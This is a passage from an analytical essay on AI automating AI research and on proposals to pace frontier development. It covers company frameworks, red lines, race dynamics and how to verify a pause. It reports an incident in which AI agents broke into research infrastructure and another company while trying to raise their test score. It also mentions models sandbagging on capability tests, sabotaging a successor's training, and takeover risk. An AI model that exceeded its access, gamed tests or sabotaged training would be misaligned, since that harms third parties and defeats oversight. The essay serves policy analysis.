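This is a good reason to put existing models to work on defence. It is a weaker reason to train new ones, because the most dangerous attackers would use models about as capable as those the leading companies build. If all the companies slowed down, attackers' models would also improve more slowly, so the argument for speed depends on someone else catching up.

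OpenAI also hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment. Pachocki notes that advances in alignment have usually come from general AI progress. His example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only when models began to reason in writing. A company that stopped all capabilities research might also lose some alignment research. Amodei's reasons are broader. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that authoritarian powers may build it if careful companies don't.

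Gizmodo quotes a June post in which Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI doing AI research would become "the determining factor of the pace of progress" within a few years. A company that believes this will expect to fall behind its competitors if it gives up automation. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he adds that greatly accelerating the field may not be the right choice for researchers collectively. OpenAI is also advertising for a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* to build systems that will "accelerate and ultimately conduct" research at the company.

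### Whether the warnings are good for business

Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Days before its June essay, Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing. According to Scientific American, sceptics see such announcements as a way to attract regulation to the frontier while Anthropic keeps racing towards it. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

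Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he objects that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and that the industry should not regulate itself. Anthropic was also telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

A slowdown could well suit the leading company because it would preserve its lead. If the rules limited research but allowed sales, the company would also spend less and could keep earning. So the critics are right that Anthropic should not write the rules. But a motive for making a claim is poor evidence that the claim is false. Bowkis and colleagues work for a government institute with no model to sell, and they reach some of the same worries through different reasoning. *RSI Is the New AGI* disputes the danger itself and calls a global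 pause a bad idea that empowers people with exaggerated fears. That view has to rest on the earlier premises, since the timing of a share sale doesn't affect whether people can check automated research.

A better test of sincerity is whether a company does anything that costs it money.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, in the same incident as the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents had also hacked into at least one other company, Modal Labs, and were trying to raise their test score. OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training in isolated environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions.

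After the breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, but some other work resumed during those weeks under stronger controls. Even Astra-class models kept running, though most of the computing power they used for reinforcement learning between 20 July and 6 August went into testing the new safety and security measures.

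A second restriction followed on 7 August, when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's safety framework. Researchers now had to run Astra in higher-security environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the decline.

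These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed. If the total was initially 100 units, Astra's use fell from about 25.5 to 10.4 and the other models' use rose from 74.5 to 87.3, so the total fell by a little over 2%. The restriction moved a risky model somewhere safer, as intended, but barely reduced the amount of training and experimentation. OpenAI draws the same lesson and says that discussions about pace should cover what happens to computing power that new controls free up.

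The episode counts against the simplest version of the sixth premise. OpenAI interrupted valuable work in the middle of a race, and in August it acted before the evidence was conclusive. However, a break-in at another company is an obvious reason to stop. When people gradually lose track of research, there is no obvious point at which to stop, because the experiments still run and the scores still rise.

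### Thresholds in the companies' frameworks

The three leading developers publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each capability calls for. The table compares how these versions treat automated research: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), and version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026).

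| Developer | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until adequate safeguards are specified |
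| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | The same, with a higher level of security |
| Anthropic | AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in key fields, including AI | An account of the risk in published reports, with the strictest measures recommended for the whole industry |

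OpenAI has made the clearest commitment to stop, but part of its threshold, an acceleration in AI progress, can be confirmed only after it has happened. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. By the time OpenAI had confirmed the acceleration, it might already have the models it had wanted to prepare for. The other part, a superhuman research agent, could give earlier warning if people could agree on when a system qualified. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold can also be confirmed only in hindsight.

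Anthropic's version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do, which fits its conditional support for a pause. The strictest precautions therefore depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measurements of how much research their agents do, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that neither has proposed a value at which those measurements would trigger limits. Pachocki wants frameworks like these to become "widely mandated safety bars" enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies, which would require someone to set the thresholds.

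### Can anyone draw the line in advance?

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if anyone crosses them (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). The researchers were divided over red lines, and even supporters saw problems with them.

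Red lines for AI development are hard to specify. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" targets the danger but is hard to measure, since even a better compiler helps AI improve. Benchmark scores are easy to measure, but a limit on them may have little to do with the danger. One participant, who works on forecasting, warned that making a red line more concrete also makes it "more decoupled" from the risk. Some participants thought enforcing a red line would require unjustifiable surveillance. Timing is also difficult, because a line would block useful work if drawn too early and achieve nothing if drawn too late. A researcher at a frontier company expected any near-term threshold to look "pretty silly" afterwards, because AI might pass it without much happening.

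A line based on human approval is similarly hard to define. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Its proposed safeguards include requiring developers to thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, which is also vague, and to be able to detect agents misusing computing power.

The interviews are more useful for these reasons than for their percentages. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 20 of the 25 participants identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed the comprehension audit, report 14 of 25 from a chart in the same study. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 also expected companies to keep such models increasingly for internal use. In the body of the paper, ten of the 20 who gave a clear answer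 expected this and another six gave mixed answers, which makes at most 16. The abstract also reports that almost all participants favoured transparency, while the body identifies five who clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. These two statements are compatible but give quite different impressions of the results.

The method may explain some of this. Field alone developed the categories for the interviews, and Claude sorted the participants' positions from the transcripts for the charts. Nobody measured whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 took part, and they may have had a special interest in the subject. The interviews also predate the events of 2026. They show that informed people disagree about red lines and why they disagree, but not what share of the field holds each view.

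People can set a limit in advance without knowing exactly where the danger begins. Nobody knows the speed at which a particular driver will crash, but a town can still set a limit of 30 miles an hour, because it is easy to measure and leaves a margin. A limit on automated research could work the same way if people accepted that it would sometimes stop harmless work. A wider margin would stop more of that work, and the people whose research it would restrict are also the most confident that they can safely move faster.

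### Racing towards a line nobody can see

Suppose AI ability runs from 0 to 100, and people lose control at some unknown level that is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Two companies have reached 30, and both would like to stop. If one moves to 31, it takes the lead and adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. Its rival then has the same reason to move to 32. By the time they reach 60, the chance of disaster has risen from 30% to 60%, although no step added more than one point. Each company might have refused to go from 30 to 60 all at once.

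If both companies knew that control failed at exactly 60, each would have a reason to stop short of it, because leading at 59 would still be valuable, while at 61 everyone would lose, including the leader. A threshold that everyone believes in is therefore partly self-enforcing if they know where it is, but if they don't, each company has a reason to go as close to it as it dares.

Honest mistakes make this worse. Suppose five companies each try to stop at the true limit of 60, but their estimates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the five estimates will be nearly 12 points too high, so the most optimistic company would stop at about 72, and the caution of the other four would not help.

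States face the same problem with less information about each other. An American official who thinks China might be slightly ahead has a reason to hurry, even if their Chinese counterpart is thinking of stopping.

Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The companies' own statements suggest a more hopeful situation. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did, which means it would rather stop together than race alone. In that case, the companies mainly need assurance that the others will slow down too. In a true prisoner's dilemma, somebody would also have to punish those who kept racing. Nobody can tell from statements which situation the companies are in. In June, Scientific American quoted a sceptic who said that "Elon Musk would never slow down". In September, according to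 Karpf, Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, but agreeing with an essay does not commit them to anything.

### Limiting the pace instead

Several proposals from 2026 would slow research without requiring anyone to identify the danger first. The most detailed is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which Lifland and colleagues published in early August. It proposes four kinds of rules for American companies.

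The simplest proposed rule is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to run finished models for outside customers. They could keep earning money but could not train anything new. Researchers could still think of ways to run models more efficiently, so progress would not stop entirely.

A longer-lasting rule would cap the computing power available for capabilities research. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. Because these shares cover all of the company's computing power, researchers could not simply move to another model, as they did at OpenAI in August.

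Companies might label capabilities research as safety research, so Lifland and colleagues would require them to publish the code and results of work done under the safety quota, with limited exceptions. A company that used the quota to improve its models would spend its own resources on work that also helped every competitor. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less informative about frontier models. The quota would start at about 5% while auditors work out the exceptions.

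A different rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, nine months is two and a half doublings, so the models doing research would have less than a fifth of the time horizon of the newest models. The public might get each model before the company could use it for research. The delay would also postpone when an AI could sabotage the training of its successor. People who doubt that progress will accelerate have little reason to object, because the rule would slow research only a little if it doesn't. If progress does accelerate, models will improve more in nine months and the rule will slow research more. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which is difficult when the same agent fixes the company's website and its training code.

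Lifland and colleagues think the best rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. Their example limit is an average of 1% a month for each of three companies. They acknowledge that this is enormous compared with aviation, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

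A monthly limit on risk also doesn't limit the total risk. If the risks are independent, three companies that each run a 1% risk every month have a combined chance of disaster of about 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30 months. A rule meant to make development slower and safer would have to lower the monthly limit as development took longer. The risk estimates would be fuzzy judgments, which people and AI systems make badly, and companies would press the assessors for lower ones. Caps on computing power are cruder but harder to manipulate. However, most of the delay from a constant cap comes early, while Lifland and colleagues would rather have the extra time late, when the systems are more dangerous and also more useful for alignment research.

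In his September essay, Amodei proposes capability checkpoints. A checkpoint is generally a level of ability at which a developer must satisfy certain conditions before going further, so it depends on what models can do instead of what companies spend. This matters if algorithms improve quickly, because a method that made training three times as efficient would let a company with a 5% cap do what used to take 15%. A checkpoint would still apply to the more capable model. But checkpoints need tests that keep up with the models, and Lifland and colleagues warn that companies might train models to do badly on those tests.

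In November, Amodei (2026) followed with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI have already committed to such evaluators. However, none of the pacing proposals would make a company show that its staff understand their research before it continues, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, so a slower company could still lose track of its research, but it would take longer.

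The Institute for Progress would make pacing conditional. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff into applications or safety work. This avoids slowing harmless research but brings back the problem of setting the threshold. Lifland and colleagues are confident only that aggressive pacing should begin by the time coding is fully automated, which they expect between 2027 and 2030, though some of them would start now. They warn that by the time everyone agreed that coding was fully automated, AI might have passed more dangerous milestones.

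### What a verifiable pause would need

American rules would not bind China, but they would probably slow its progress, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Slowing down only in the United States could therefore gain a year at most, whereas an international agreement might gain several years or even decades.

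Anthropic says such an agreement would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent but notes that such arrangements took decades to build. Training runs are also much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips have many legitimate uses. A country that secretly continued development could take the lead.

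Inspectors would probably start with the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used for training, track chips and verify their use. Lifland and colleagues think embedded auditors and legal penalties would be enough within the United States. Between rival states, they would add equipment such as taps on network connections inside data centres, and chips modified so that they can run models but not train them. An agreement would also have to deal with "dark compute", chips that inspectors don't know about.

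Inspectors who monitor chips can't always tell what the chips are being used for. Much of reinforcement learning is running a model and grading its answers, which can look like serving a customer. A company could also pay an outside customer to generate the data and send it back. Lifland and colleagues would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations, but inspectors would then have to trace data as well as chips.

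Small evasions matter more under stricter limits. If the rules let a company use 5% of its computing power for capabilities research, and it secretly uses another 5% that it hides from auditors, it doubles the computing power it uses for that research. An agreement's collapse could also be dangerous, because countries might by then have built up large stocks of chips that the rules had kept out of research, and they could start using them all for research at once. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that each side of an international deal be able to destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down.
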